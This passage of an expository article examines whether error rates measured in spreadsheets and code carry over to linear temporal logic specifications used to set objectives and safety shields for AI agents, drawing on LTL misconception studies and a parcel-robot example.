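# Do spreadsheet and code error rates carry over to formal logical specifications?

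## Error rates in spreadsheets and code, and what a logical specification is

A formal specification states, in a formal logic, what a system must do but not how to do it. Researchers use specifications to give AI systems their objectives. For example, a robot learns to make a logical formula true, or a monitor stops the robot whenever its next move could make one false. People write these formulas, and they make mistakes, as they do in other formal text. The large-scale counts of such mistakes come from spreadsheets and program code, where researchers have found errors in a few percent of cells and lines. That figure could serve as a base rate for specifications, meaning an error frequency observed in one task and used as a first estimate for another. How good the estimate is depends on what the spreadsheet and code figures count, and on what a logical formula is.

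### The base rates

Most of the numbers come from two sources. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, compiles industrial data on code and laboratory data on spreadsheets. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2009), in *Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited spreadsheets that organizations were using.

| Material | What the rate counts | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
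| More than 6,000 code inspections in industry | Errors found per line | 1.9% | Panko |
| National Software Quality Experiment | Errors found per line | 2.0% | Panko |
| 2,500 code reviews at Cisco | Errors found per line | 3.2% | Panko |
| 2.5 million lines at AT&T, over eight releases | Errors found per line | 3.7% | Panko |
| 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone | Cells in error | 3.9% | Panko |
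| 50 operational spreadsheets, 270,722 formulas | Formula cells with a wrong result | 0.87% | Powell and colleagues |
| The same 50 spreadsheets | Formula cells with a wrong result or poor practice | 1.79% | Powell and colleagues |

The error rate for spreadsheet cells is usually given as a range. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) still put it at roughly 1% to 5%, and define it as the number of cells in error compared with the number of cells that calculate something.

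Powell and colleagues did their audit because they distrusted an earlier average error rate of 5.2%. Of the 43 spreadsheets behind that figure, 30 came from one report in which auditors had logged "issues" with early drafts, and the developers presumably went on to fix many of those issues. Without that report, the average fell to 1.3% across 13 spreadsheets. Panko objects that the Dartmouth audits took an average of 3.25 hours per spreadsheet, whereas inspections lasting about a person-week found errors in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells. The objection is fair, and Powell and colleagues themselves say their procedure almost certainly underestimates the true rate. Their auditors had no access to the people who had built the spreadsheets, so they let a suspicious formula pass if they could not be sure it was wrong.

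The averages differ less than this dispute suggests, and much less than individual spreadsheets do. By the broader definition of error, 46% of the audited spreadsheets had rates below 2%, while several had rates above 10% and one reached 28%. Powell and colleagues conclude that errors are "not a constant factor" and presumably depend on the situation and the developer's skill. This variation makes it harder to justify applying a single error rate to a new kind of text.

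### The claim of a common human error rate

The case for applying spreadsheet and code error rates to logical specifications rests on a claim about human error in general. According to Panko, researchers in different fields noticed in the 1980s that they were finding nearly identical error rates for tasks of similar cognitive complexity. People made between one and five errors per hundred simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing, calculating or composing a program statement.

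*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) sorts error rates into three levels: mechanical actions, whole thoughts and finished products. People get 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions, such as typing a character or pointing at a cell, wrong. The error rate is 2% to 5% for whole thoughts, such as a sentence, a line of code or a spreadsheet formula. The finished product almost always contains a mistake, because small rates compound. If each of N formulas is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − e)^N, which is 87% when e is 2% and N is 100.

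A formula in temporal logic seems to express a complete thought in symbols, as a spreadsheet formula or a line of code does. If the error rate depends on how difficult the thought is and hardly at all on the notation, then 2% to 5% of temporal logic formulas should be wrong, and there is no need for a separate study of people who write logic.

The weak point in Panko's claim is the phrase "comparable cognitive complexity". Panko offers no measure of complexity beyond the three levels, so someone who found errors in 30% of formulas could always reply that the task must have been harder. The claim can therefore predict error rates for a new notation only after someone has judged how hard the notation is. There are reasons to think temporal logic is hard. Panko remarks that most lines of code are very simple and that compilers catch most misplaced parentheses. A parser catches those in logic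 too, but a formula with several nested temporal operators is not a simple line.

Error rates also depend on working conditions. Panko reprints multipliers from a 1983 handbook on human reliability, in which moderately high stress raises the error rate on tasks that need diagnosis and decisions fivefold for skilled workers and tenfold for novices. A base rate of 2% then becomes 10% for skilled workers and 20% for novices. The common rate is therefore best read as a summary of the tasks that people have measured, under ordinary conditions. The direct test for temporal logic is to count errors in the formulas, which researchers have done.

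### A robot and two formulas

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977, is a logic for sequences of states. The basic facts that can hold or not hold at each state are called atomic propositions. The whole sequence is called a trace, and a formula is either true or false of it.

Suppose an office manager wants a robot to bring parcels from a shelf to a desk. She writes down two requirements. The robot must never enter the stairwell, and it must go to the shelf and then to the desk. These requirements need only three propositions, *shelf*, *desk* and *stairs*, each true when the robot is at that place. Software has to work out from the robot's position which of them are true. In *SpecRLBench*, a set of test environments for robots that learn from LTL, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) call this software a labelling function. It turns the robot's path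 into a trace.

LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definitions. At step i of a trace:

- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true at step i or some later step, and φ is true at every step from i until then.
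- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true at step i or at some later step. It abbreviates "true U φ".
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true at step i and at every later step. It abbreviates ¬F ¬φ.

A formula is true of a trace if it is true at step 0. The manager's first requirement becomes the safety formula G ¬*stairs*. The second becomes the task formula F (*shelf* ∧ X F *desk*), which means that the robot is at the shelf at some step and at the desk at a later step. If the manager also wanted the robot to keep away from the desk until it had been to the shelf, she could add ¬*desk* U *shelf*.

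Here are two short traces. In each, the last entry repeats forever, because LTL in its usual form describes infinite sequences.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | corridor | shelf | corridor | desk |
| Run B | desk | stairs | shelf | shelf |

Run A satisfies the safety formula because *stairs* never holds. The task formula is easiest to check from the inside out. *Desk* holds at step 3, so F *desk* is true at step 2 and X F *desk* is true at step 1. *Shelf* also holds at step 1, so the part in brackets is true there, and the whole formula is true at step 0. The extra formula ¬*desk* U *shelf* also holds, because the robot reaches the shelf at step 1 and is not at the desk before that.

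Run B violates all three. The robot is on the stairs at step 1. It visits the shelf only from step 2 on and never gets to the desk afterwards. It also starts at the desk, before it has been to the shelf.

The two main formulas fail in different ways. After the first two steps of Run B, the safety formula can no longer be satisfied, whatever the robot does next. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues call such an opening a bad prefix, and define a safety formula as one where every violation has a bad prefix. The task formula has no bad prefix, because however long the robot delays, it could still go to the shelf and then to the desk. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes the two classes informally: a safety formula means that something bad never happens, and a guarantee formula means that something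 good eventually happens.

### How a formula becomes an objective

A learning algorithm needs a number to maximize, but a formula is only true or false of a whole run. To make the formula usable for learning, software compiles it into an automaton, a graph of states with rules for moving between them. The graph for the manager's task has three states, which could be labeled "nothing yet", "shelf visited" and "done". The automaton moves to the second state when *shelf* holds and to the third when *desk* holds at a later step. The safety formula adds a dead state, which the automaton enters on any step onto the stairs and can never leave.

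Abate and colleagues describe the usual way to attach rewards. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever the automaton visits an accepting state (here "done"), and it chooses its actions based on both its surroundings and the automaton's state. It needs both because, in the corridor, the robot should head for the shelf if it has not been there and for the desk if it has. Discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, distorts this scheme a little, but researchers have refined it so that the agent with the highest reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

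Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, still describe the automaton, often with extra rewards for partial progress, as the standard approach. Their example formula is F (A ∧ X F (B ∧ X F C)) ∧ G ¬D, which is the manager's pair of requirements with one more stop on the route. Building the automaton takes time doubly exponential in the number of propositions in the worst case, so they propose an alternative. A neural network takes the run so far as input and predicts whether the robot will go on to satisfy the formula, and the agent uses the network's internal features in place of the automaton's state. The network's training labels still come from the formula, so a wrong formula gives wrong labels, just as it would give a wrong automaton.

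The other way to get from a formula to behaviour is a shield, a monitor that blocks actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build theirs from an automaton that recognizes the bad prefixes of a safety formula. They pair it with a model of the environment, compute an upper bound on the probability of a violation in each situation, and let the agent choose only among options that keep the worst case under a set threshold. They prove that the shield admits exactly the safe policies, meaning those that satisfy the formula with at least the required probability. The theorem does not show that the formula itself is the right one.

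At every step, a shield allows or blocks each action available to an agent. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning (2026)* tests shields on a simulated grid where a robot can slip into lava. With the permitted risk set at 1% or 0.1%, the shielded robots committed only a few violations during training. The unshielded robot reached a reasonable score but kept falling into the lava. *MENTOR (2026)* applies a shield to language-model agents that operate software tools. It combines temporal requirements from a procedural manual with constraints on the tools' inputs, and blocks any tool call that would violate the manual.

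### Encoding errors, intent errors and oracles

Suppose the engineer who translates the manager's second requirement writes F *shelf* ∧ F *desk*. The formula reads naturally as "eventually the shelf and eventually the desk", but it doesn't require that order. Run B satisfies it, since the robot is at the desk at step 0 and at the shelf at step 2. This is an encoding error because the formula does not mean what its author intended. Run A also satisfies the formula, so an engineer who tried it only on a good run would not notice the error.

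The correct translation, F (*shelf* ∧ X F *desk*), matches the written requirement exactly, but a robot can satisfy it by driving past the shelf empty-handed and parking at the desk. The manager wanted parcels, but she never wrote that the robot had to pick one up, probably because it seemed too obvious. In an intent error like this one, the formula means what its author meant, but the stated requirement was not what people wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier (2026)*, a paper on software that AI agents write, gives a similar example, which its authors admit they had not thought of either: a key-value store, a simple kind of database, must store the values its users supply. Few people who ask for one would think to specify this. The paper uses the name "requirement gap" for the difference between what the requirements permit and what responsible stakeholders would accept, and attributes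 part of it to intent being partly tacit.

The distinction between intent errors and encoding errors is similar to an older one but not the same. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, follows the psychologist James Reason in separating mistakes, where the plan is wrong, from slips and lapses, where the plan is right but the execution goes wrong. An engineer who believes that F *shelf* ∧ F *desk* specifies the order has made a mistake in Reason's sense, but it is still an encoding error because the requirement was correct. Laboratory error rates exclude almost all intent errors because the experimenter gives participants the requirement.

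Panko points out that calling anything an error requires a standard outside the text. In software testing that standard is the test oracle, an independent way to tell whether an output is right. For the robot's route planner, the oracle could be a list of distances measured with a tape. For a formula, the output is a verdict on a run, and the oracle has to be a person or procedure that can judge the run without consulting the formula. The manager can do this for Run B, which she would reject at once. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only oracle for specifications, and even the user is imperfect. The manager would very likely approve Run A if she saw it as a row in a table, unless she thought to ask where the parcel was.

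### Four conditions for a transfer

The spreadsheet and code error rates carry over to formulas like these only if the unit of text and the definition of error are the same, and the authors and the checking are comparable.

Even within spreadsheets, errors can be counted in different units. People copy formulas, so one error can affect many cells. In the audits by Powell and colleagues, 483 separate errors produced 4,855 bad cells, an average of about ten per error. Panko prefers to count an error once, in the cell where it arose. In LTL, G ¬*stairs* counts as one formula, and so does this one from Guo and colleagues, which has five nested temporal operators: ¬b U ((c ∨ d) ∧ (¬e U (f ∧ F (g ∧ (¬h U (i ∧ F l)))))).

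An error rate can change by more than a factor of ten depending on whether errors are counted per cell, per person or per some other unit. Coblenz, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Kale*, gave 12 people tasks in Google Sheets that included seven traps, such as inserting rows next to a range that a formula already used. On six of the traps, 30% to 83% of the participants who could have fallen into the trap left the error in the finished sheet, and on the seventh nobody did. These figures are compatible with a cell error rate of 1% to 5%, because they measure the share of people who made each error rather than the share of cells that were wrong, and because the researchers chose traps they expected people to fall into.

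Definitions of error differ just as much. According to a summary on the developer blog mikeconley.ca, the Cisco researchers counted defects in 300 of the 2,500 reviews, and a defect was any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Many such changes only make code easier to read. Mäntylä and Lassenius, in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from industrial and student reviews and found that 75% had no effect on what the software visibly did. If the same share held at Cisco, about 0.8% of lines, a quarter of the 3.2% reported, would contain an error that a user could notice. That is close to the 0.87% of formula cells with wrong results in the Dartmouth audits, though the agreement may be a coincidence.

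The laboratory rate comes from people working alone on set tasks, the Cisco rate from professional programmers, and the Dartmouth rate from a mix of novice and expert spreadsheet developers. None of these rates comes from logicians or language models.

The condition people most easily overlook is how much a text had been checked before its errors were counted. Experimenters compare a laboratory spreadsheet with a known solution as soon as its builder has finished. Inspectors look at code partway through development, and Panko estimates that programmers remove roughly 90% of a program's errors before delivery. Inspections also vary. At Cisco, 50 developers did lightweight reviews with no meetings, as the reviewing software's founder Jason Cohen told Dr. Dobb's, and AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* makes clear that "defect density" there means the defects they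 found. The Dartmouth spreadsheets had been in use for some time. The error rate for newly written formulas would therefore differ from the rate for formulas in a deployed system.

None of these conditions clearly holds for specifications for AI systems. These specifications are shorter and more abstract than programs, which changes both the unit in which errors are counted and how hard that unit is to write. Their writers include both specialists and language models. Most of the known error rates rest on a definition that excludes intent errors, and the most common kind of check is unavailable without an oracle. Optimization by an agent doesn't change the number of errors in the formula, but it does change their consequences. For example, if a learning algorithm is rewarded just for reaching the desk, it has no incentive to stop for the parcel.

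## Shorter texts: errors per cell, per line and per formula

The office manager's requirements fit into two short formulas, while the software that drives a parcel robot can run to thousands of lines. That difference in length is the simplest reason to expect fewer errors in a specification than in a program. By the compounding formula, 1 − (1 − e)^N, a program of 1,000 lines with an error rate e of 2% per line almost certainly contains an error, and the expected number is 20. If writing a formula is about as error-prone as writing a line of code, with e between 2% and 4%, a specification of ten formulas has only an 18% to 34% chance of containing any error.

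The arithmetic is sound, but the 2% to 4% error rate comes from lines of code. A formula may be harder to get right than a line of code, and researchers have now counted errors in formulas directly.

### How the LTL studies worked

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist give a talk on using LTL to plan robots' movements. The talk opened with a short introduction to LTL that contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

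The researchers tested three skills: writing a formula for an English sentence, describing a formula in English, and deciding whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Most questions were about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light, so participants didn't need to know about any particular application.

The work started in 2020 with 90 students in an applied logic course, who wrote questions for one another and answered them. Software showed the students more of the questions that were drawing conflicting answers. The researchers then built a test from the questions that had exposed the most misconceptions, after editing the wording. In 2021 they gave it to 57 students who had had four lectures, a lab and two assignments on the subject. They then gave it to 29 researchers who already knew LTL, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods. In 2022, 11 students took a similar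 test while explaining their reasoning aloud.

The writing part of the test had five sentences. One requires that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on then or later, which in LTL is G (*red* → F *blue*). Another requires the red light to be on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. A correct answer is ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*), which means that the light stays off until a state where it is on, and is off in every state after that. Any formula with the right meaning counted as correct.

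*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to other universities and to attendees of a research symposium. Some of these groups wrote formulas in both ordinary LTL and LTLf, a version of the logic for traces that end.

| Published | Who answered | Wrong when writing a formula | Wrong when describing a formula |
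|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 2023 | 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 2023 | 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| 2024 | 22 students on a course about self-programming agents | 21% | 16% |
| 2024 | 18 students on the same course a year later | 25% | 16% |
| 2024 | 24 people reached through a symposium on temporal logic in AI | 34% | 20% |
| 2024 | 31 novices with only a textbook to go on | 66% | 48% |
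| 2024 | 24 students on the novices' course, after a lecture | 63% | 39% |

Every group made more mistakes when writing than when reading. The lowest error rate for writing, 21%, is five to ten times the rate for lines of code. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differed. For instance, the novices' second test was harder than their first, so the small drop from 66% to 63% understates how much they learned.

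Judging traces was much easier. In the 2024 data, the students on the agents course got only 2% to 3% of these questions wrong, and the symposium group 8%. So trained people match the familiar base rates in temporal logic when they check a single run against a finished formula, but writing the formula requires getting every possible run right.

### How firm the figures are

The researchers' 28% error rate matters most for AI objectives, but it rests on little data. The 29 people each wrote two formulas, and about 16 of the 58 were wrong, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 18% to 40%. Far larger collections exist for other logics. *Right or Wrong* (2024), for example, analyzes more than 97,000 executions by novices learning Alloy, a declarative language for modeling software. No collection of that size exists for people who write LTL professionally.

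The 2024 paper suggests that good teaching can lower the error rate. Before the 22 students on the agents course took the test in the table, they answered the original LTL test as homework and got 92% of its 19 questions right. Only five of those questions asked for a formula. If all the wrong answers were to those five, about 30% of the formulas would have been wrong, but the true share was presumably lower.

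Newer data come from an online tutor that the same research group built. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 530 (23%) wrong. The questions are multiple choice, and some ask about traces, which should make them easier than writing a formula from scratch. But the tutor builds its wrong options from known misconceptions and gives each learner more questions on their weak points. The 23% is therefore not an error rate for written formulas, though the data do show that the same misconceptions turn up in a much larger group than the original classes.

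The group returned to three of the writing questions in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that people trained in LTL had written a correct formula for these only 43% to 44% of the time across the earlier surveys. It lists eight different wrong formulas for the sentence about the red light being on exactly once. The researchers then recruited 50 people without assuming any knowledge of LTL and never showed them a formula. They only accepted or rejected example traces, while software eliminated the formulas that disagreed with their choices. They ended up with the correct formula 56% of the time. Apparently the requirements were clear enough, and much of the difficulty lay in putting them into LTL.

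### What people get wrong

The most common mistake is to leave out G ("always"). When asked for a formula about the red and blue lights, people write *red* → F *blue* instead of G(*red* → F *blue*). Without the G, the implication applies only at step 0, so if the red light is off then, the formula is true whatever the lights do afterwards. In every round of the 2023 study, every writing question had at least one answer with this mistake. The same omission would turn the manager's safety formula, G ¬*stairs*, into ¬*stairs*, which only forbids the robot to start in the stairwell.

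English usage makes this omission more likely. Gordon (2025), in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, reanalyzed the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of the 2023 study. A sentence like "The door will open when you approach" can describe a single occasion or a standing rule, and speakers rarely say which, but anyone writing it in LTL has to choose. "And" causes a similar problem. Someone who says they got on a horse and rode into the sunset means in that order, but ∧ doesn't specify an order. The engineer who wrote F *shelf* ∧ F *desk* for the parcel robot may have assumed that it did.

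Gordon linked 12 of the researchers' 15 mistakes and 12 of the students' 25 to such features of English. In 23 of these 24 cases, the formula left out something that the sentence implied. Gordon alone classified the answers, and concedes that some may have been random slips. The pattern is still striking because specialists had selected the sentences, some of them written by students, and reworded them to remove ambiguities.

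Other formulas have the right parts at the wrong time step. To say that the red light is on exactly once, one of the researchers wrote ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ G ¬*red*), leaving out the X. Since "always" includes the current step, the part in brackets requires the light to be both on and off at the same moment, so no run can satisfy the formula. Leaving out the X is sometimes harmless. Without it, F (*shelf* ∧ X F *desk*) keeps its meaning as long as the robot can't be at the shelf and the desk at once.

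Notation can also cause mistakes. The students in 2021 used a language in which the operator X is called "after". Some of them put it between two clauses, as in English, and wrote the equivalent of "red after not red". The software accepted this because it silently inserted an "and" between neighboring terms. The language's maintainers have since agreed to change that rule.

People make mistakes with "until" both when reading and when writing formulas. When writing, they often wrongly add an operator, as in G *red* U ¬*red* for a light that stays on until it goes off. G *red* means that the light is on forever, so it can never go off. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but it is satisfiable under the definition of U in their appendix. If the red light is off at step 0, the right-hand side holds immediately, there are no earlier steps for the left-hand side to cover,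 and the formula is true. The formula is therefore equivalent to ¬*red*. It is a wrong answer either way, so the mistake shouldn't affect their counts. Still, people who specialize in LTL mistakes misjudged a formula of five symbols, and the error remained in the published paper.

When reading formulas, half of the students in 2021 and 9 of the 11 in 2022 showed signs of believing that the right-hand side of an "until" need never happen. The formula ¬*desk* U *shelf* requires a robot to reach the shelf at some point, but such a reader would think the robot could satisfy it by standing in the corridor forever. Other readers assume that the left-hand side has to stop. The talk *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination. The formula *on* U *destination* allows the motor to keep running after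 the robot arrives, though most people would expect it to switch off.

A related mistake is to read "eventually" as referring to the first time something happens. To express that the light is on exactly once, many people wrote F (*red* ∧ X G ¬*red*), which means that the light is on at some step and stays off afterwards. A light that flashes fifty times before going dark also satisfies this formula, because it stays off after the fiftieth flash. In the 2024 data, 14 people made this mistake, including some from the symposium. Greenman and colleagues also found the assumption in a published robotics paper, *The Logical Options Framework* (2021), and in research talks.

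### The choice of unit

At the researchers' error rate of 28% per formula, the probability of at least one error in ten formulas is 1 − 0.72^10, or 96%. At the 21% rate of the best group in the table, it is 91%. The estimate of 18% to 34% was far too low because it applied a per-line error rate for code to whole formulas.

Dividing the formula into smaller parts makes the familiar rates reappear. G (*red* → F *blue*) has five symbols, if one counts operators and propositions and ignores brackets. The shortest correct answers to the five writing questions have between five and nine. If each of k symbols is wrong with probability s, independently of the rest, the whole formula is right with probability (1 − s)^k. Setting this equal to 72% gives

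s = 1 − 0.72^(1/k).

For a formula with six symbols, s is about 5%. It is 6.4% for five symbols and 3.6% for nine. These values are close to the top of the usual 1% to 5% range for spreadsheet cells.

A spreadsheet cell that calculates something usually contains several symbols, such as a function, a range and a multiplication, so its error rate is better compared with the rate for a whole LTL formula than with the rate for one symbol. Panko's rates are 2% to 5% for a whole spreadsheet formula and 0.2% to 0.5% for a keystroke. Whole LTL formulas go wrong at least five times as often as whole spreadsheet formulas, and LTL symbols go wrong at least ten times as often as keystrokes, so the spreadsheet rates don't carry over in either comparison.

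One could defend the common error rate by arguing that choosing a temporal operator, such as G or F, takes more thought than pressing a key. A six-symbol formula might then require several decisions, each with an ordinary chance of error. If so, sentences that need longer formulas should produce more mistakes. At a constant 4.3% per symbol, which fits the average length of the five answers, people would get 33% of nine-symbol formulas wrong and 20% of five-symbol ones.

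Gordon's counts allow a rough check of whether longer formulas lead to more errors. Two of the five sentences have correct formulas with five symbols, and the other three need nine. Researchers and students together made 11 mistakes linked to English on the two short formulas and 13 on the three long ones, or 5.5 per sentence against 4.3. The numbers are small and leave out 16 other mistakes, but they show no sign that length drives the error rate. It probably matters more whether the sentence leaves an "always" or an "and then" unstated. A fixed rate per symbol is therefore convenient for conversion but does little to explain why people make mistakes.

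Estimating the risk for a whole specification requires an error rate and a count in the same unit. Sixty symbols at 5.3% each give a 96% chance of at least one error, and so do ten formulas at 28% each. Anyone who has only a rate per line or cell first needs to know how many lines or cells are as difficult as one formula. On the researchers' figures, one formula is about as risky as 8 lines of code at 4% each or 16 lines at 2% each, since either gives a 28% chance of an error.

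A short specification still has fewer errors in total. Ten formulas at a 28% error rate contain 2.8 wrong ones on average, compared with 20 errors in 1,000 lines of code at 2%, so a reviewer has much less to find. But the author of a specification of ordinary size still can't expect it to be free of errors before anyone has checked it.

### Reasons to adjust the rate

Several features of the studies make their error rates higher than we should expect in everyday use. The most obvious is that the questions were kept because they had provoked mistakes. It is hard to say how much difference this makes, but one of the five sentences has a very common form, "Whenever this happens, that must follow", which also describes a request and its response or an alarm and its shutdown. The study's version was about red and blue lights. Since the five sentences were assigned at random, about 12 of the researchers'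 58 answers concerned this one, and at least two of them left out the "always". That would be an error rate of 17% or more for a routine requirement, though two mistakes are too few to give a reliable percentage.

Time pressure probably raised the symposium figure of 34%. The attendees had 15 minutes, and only ten finished within that time, although others completed the test later. The researchers in the 2023 study were unpaid volunteers with little reason to double-check. A few of the answers counted as mistakes were also arguably correct. In 2021, 18 student answers, about 6% of the formulas those students wrote, correctly formalized a different but reasonable reading of the sentence, such as taking "turn on" to mean a switch from off to on. Only one of the researchers' answers was of this kind, after some rewording.

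Participants were also supposed to work without a semantic checker, a program that can show which traces a formula allows. A checker would have immediately shown anyone who wrote ¬*red* U (*red* ∧ G ¬*red*) that no run satisfies it. It helps less with *red* → F *blue*, because the author has to think to check a run in which the red light comes on late. Greenman and colleagues point out that a checker finds no conflict between the system and the formula if both contain the same misunderstanding.

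Other features make the rates too low. A world of three lights is unusually simple, and real specifications contain longer formulas. Their requirements are seldom as carefully worded as the five test sentences. The test also supplied the propositions, whereas an engineer has to decide what *shelf* means and how the software will recognize it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) counts 29 badly formulated propositions and 18 missing temporal operators among the faults in formulas written by language models. If people have similar trouble with propositions, the studies with lights missed a large source of errors.

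An error rate between 10% and 30% seems reasonable for an unchecked formula by someone who knows LTL, though this is a judgment that the studies don't settle. At that rate, the chance of at least one error in ten formulas is 65% to 97%. For the chance to be only 34%, the figure allowed by the argument from length, the true rate would have to be 4%, a seventh of what Greenman and colleagues measured among researchers. The known biases are large, but probably not large enough to explain that difference.

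The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and they clearly aren't. An author who believes that "always" goes without saying will leave it out repeatedly. In the 2024 study, the 14 people who misused "eventually" produced 24 wrong answers between them, since many repeated the mistake in both versions of the logic. This clustering makes an error-free specification more likely than the calculation suggests. Suppose that half of all authors get 10% of their formulas wrong and the other half 46%. The average is still 28%, but the chance that a random author makes at least one error in ten formulas falls from 96% to 82%. If 28% of authors got every formula wrong and the rest made no errors, that chance would be 28%.

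Clustering leaves the expected number of wrong formulas at 2.8 but concentrates them in fewer specifications, each of which then has several errors with the same cause. That is worse than scattered errors if the formulas are meant to back each other up. An engineer who adds a second safety formula as a precaution gains little if both lack the same "always".

### What one wrong symbol does

Error rates alone can't show whether short specifications are safer, because an error in a logical formula may do more harm than an error in a spreadsheet cell. A wrong cell usually gives a wrong number, which may be off by a little or a lot, and it affects only the cells that refer to it. Sometimes the result is absurd enough for someone to notice.

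Removing one symbol from a formula can remove nearly all of its content. Over four steps, *stairs* can be true or false in 16 different patterns. G ¬*stairs* allows only the one in which the robot is never on the stairs, but without the G, the formula allows eight. Over ten steps, the correct formula allows one pattern out of 1,024 and the shortened one allows 512. The difference grows with the length of the run because G applies to every step.

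Not every wrong symbol has this effect. The tutor by Prasad and colleagues uses the rule that whenever an engine is on, a headlight will be on then or later: G (*engine* → F *headlight*). Changing this formula by one symbol can have very different results:

- Without the G, the rule covers only step 0. If the engine is off at the start, the headlight never has to come on.
- With F in place of the G, a single step with the engine off is enough to satisfy the formula.
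- Without the F, the headlight has to be on at every step at which the engine is on. This is stricter than the original, so any run that satisfies it also satisfies the intended rule.

A formula that is too strict may make a robot slow or its task impossible, but it doesn't permit anything the author wanted to forbid. Designers also tend to notice the error because the robot fails at something it should be able to do, a warning they don't get when a formula is too weak. A specification usually joins its formulas with "and", so the others still apply when one is too weak, but if no run can satisfy one of them, no run can satisfy the specification.

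One wrong symbol can also do great harm in a spreadsheet, such as a minus sign in front of a large sum, and nobody seems to have measured the average harm per wrong symbol in either medium. But it is probably higher in temporal logic, because a specification has few symbols, most of them govern many steps, and readers can't spot a wrong true-or-false verdict by its size, as they sometimes can with a number. People's mistakes are also mostly omissions, which tend to go unnoticed. If the manager's engineer forgot the G in G ¬*stairs*, the robot could use the stairwell all day, and the monitor would report no violations.

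## More abstract language: errors that logic adds and removes

Moving from spreadsheets and code to logic often replaces one kind of error with another. For example, people apply a rule to every row of a spreadsheet by copying a formula down a column, and they can miss a row. In temporal logic, they apply a rule to every step of a run by writing the operator G ("always") once. They can't accidentally skip a single step this way, but they can forget the G.

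### What disappears and what remains

A logical formula refers to things by name, so its author can't click on the wrong cell or copy a reference that shifts when it should have stayed fixed. A formula that covers every step needs no copies, so copying can't spread one mistake over many cells, the way it did in the Dartmouth audits. Logic also removes overwriting errors, in which someone using a finished spreadsheet types a number over a formula and the cell no longer responds to its inputs. Panko describes this error, which the first version of the taxonomy missed.

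Many programming errors also cannot occur in a formula, because it has no loops to stop one round early, no variables to leave uninitialized and no assignments to put in the wrong order. Some of these errors do have counterparts in logic. For example, a missing X operator is much like an off-by-one error in a loop. The labelling function and the compiler that builds the automaton are still ordinary programs with ordinary bugs.

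Typing slips still occur in logical specifications. A parser will accept *desk* where the engineer meant *shelf*, and a tool that treats any unknown word as a new proposition will also accept G ¬*stiars*, with *stairs* misspelled. The labelling function never makes *stiars* true, so every run satisfies the formula, including runs that go down the stairwell.

Omissions also remain, and they are the larger problem. In spreadsheets that 82 people built for Panko, 41% of the errors were mechanical, 28% were logic errors and 21% were omissions. About half of the mechanical errors were slips, such as typing the wrong number. The rest were memory lapses, many of them made while reading a series of unit costs. If a logical notation prevented every mechanical error and changed nothing else, a cell error rate of 3.9% would fall only to 2.3%.

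Even that overstates the benefit, because logic mostly removes mechanical errors, and people catch many of those themselves. Panko recounts a 1984 study in which C. M. Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems. Six in ten of their errors were errors of execution, such as a wrong calculation, and the students noticed 83% of these as they worked. Skipped steps made up 9% of the errors, but the students noticed none of them, so skipped steps accounted for 29% of the errors in the final answers.

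### The errors that logic adds

Logic textbooks teach that "every" usually goes with "if … then" and "some" with "and". In LTL, G corresponds to "every" and F to "some". Suppose the parcel robot must be at its charging dock whenever its battery is low.

- Meant: G (*low* → *dock*)
- Written: G (*low* ∧ *dock*)

The second formula requires that, at every step, the battery is low and the robot is docked. No working robot could satisfy it, so the engineer would soon notice the error.

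The opposite confusion is harder to notice. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, surveyed people with a working knowledge of a timed temporal logic. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed v should go over 100 and stay there for 20 seconds. Writing F≤30 for "at some time within 30 seconds" and G≤20 for "throughout the next 20 seconds", one respondent's answer compares with the requirement as follows:

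- Meant: F≤30 (v > 100 ∧ G≤20 v > 100)
- Written: F≤30 (v > 100 → G≤20 v > 100)

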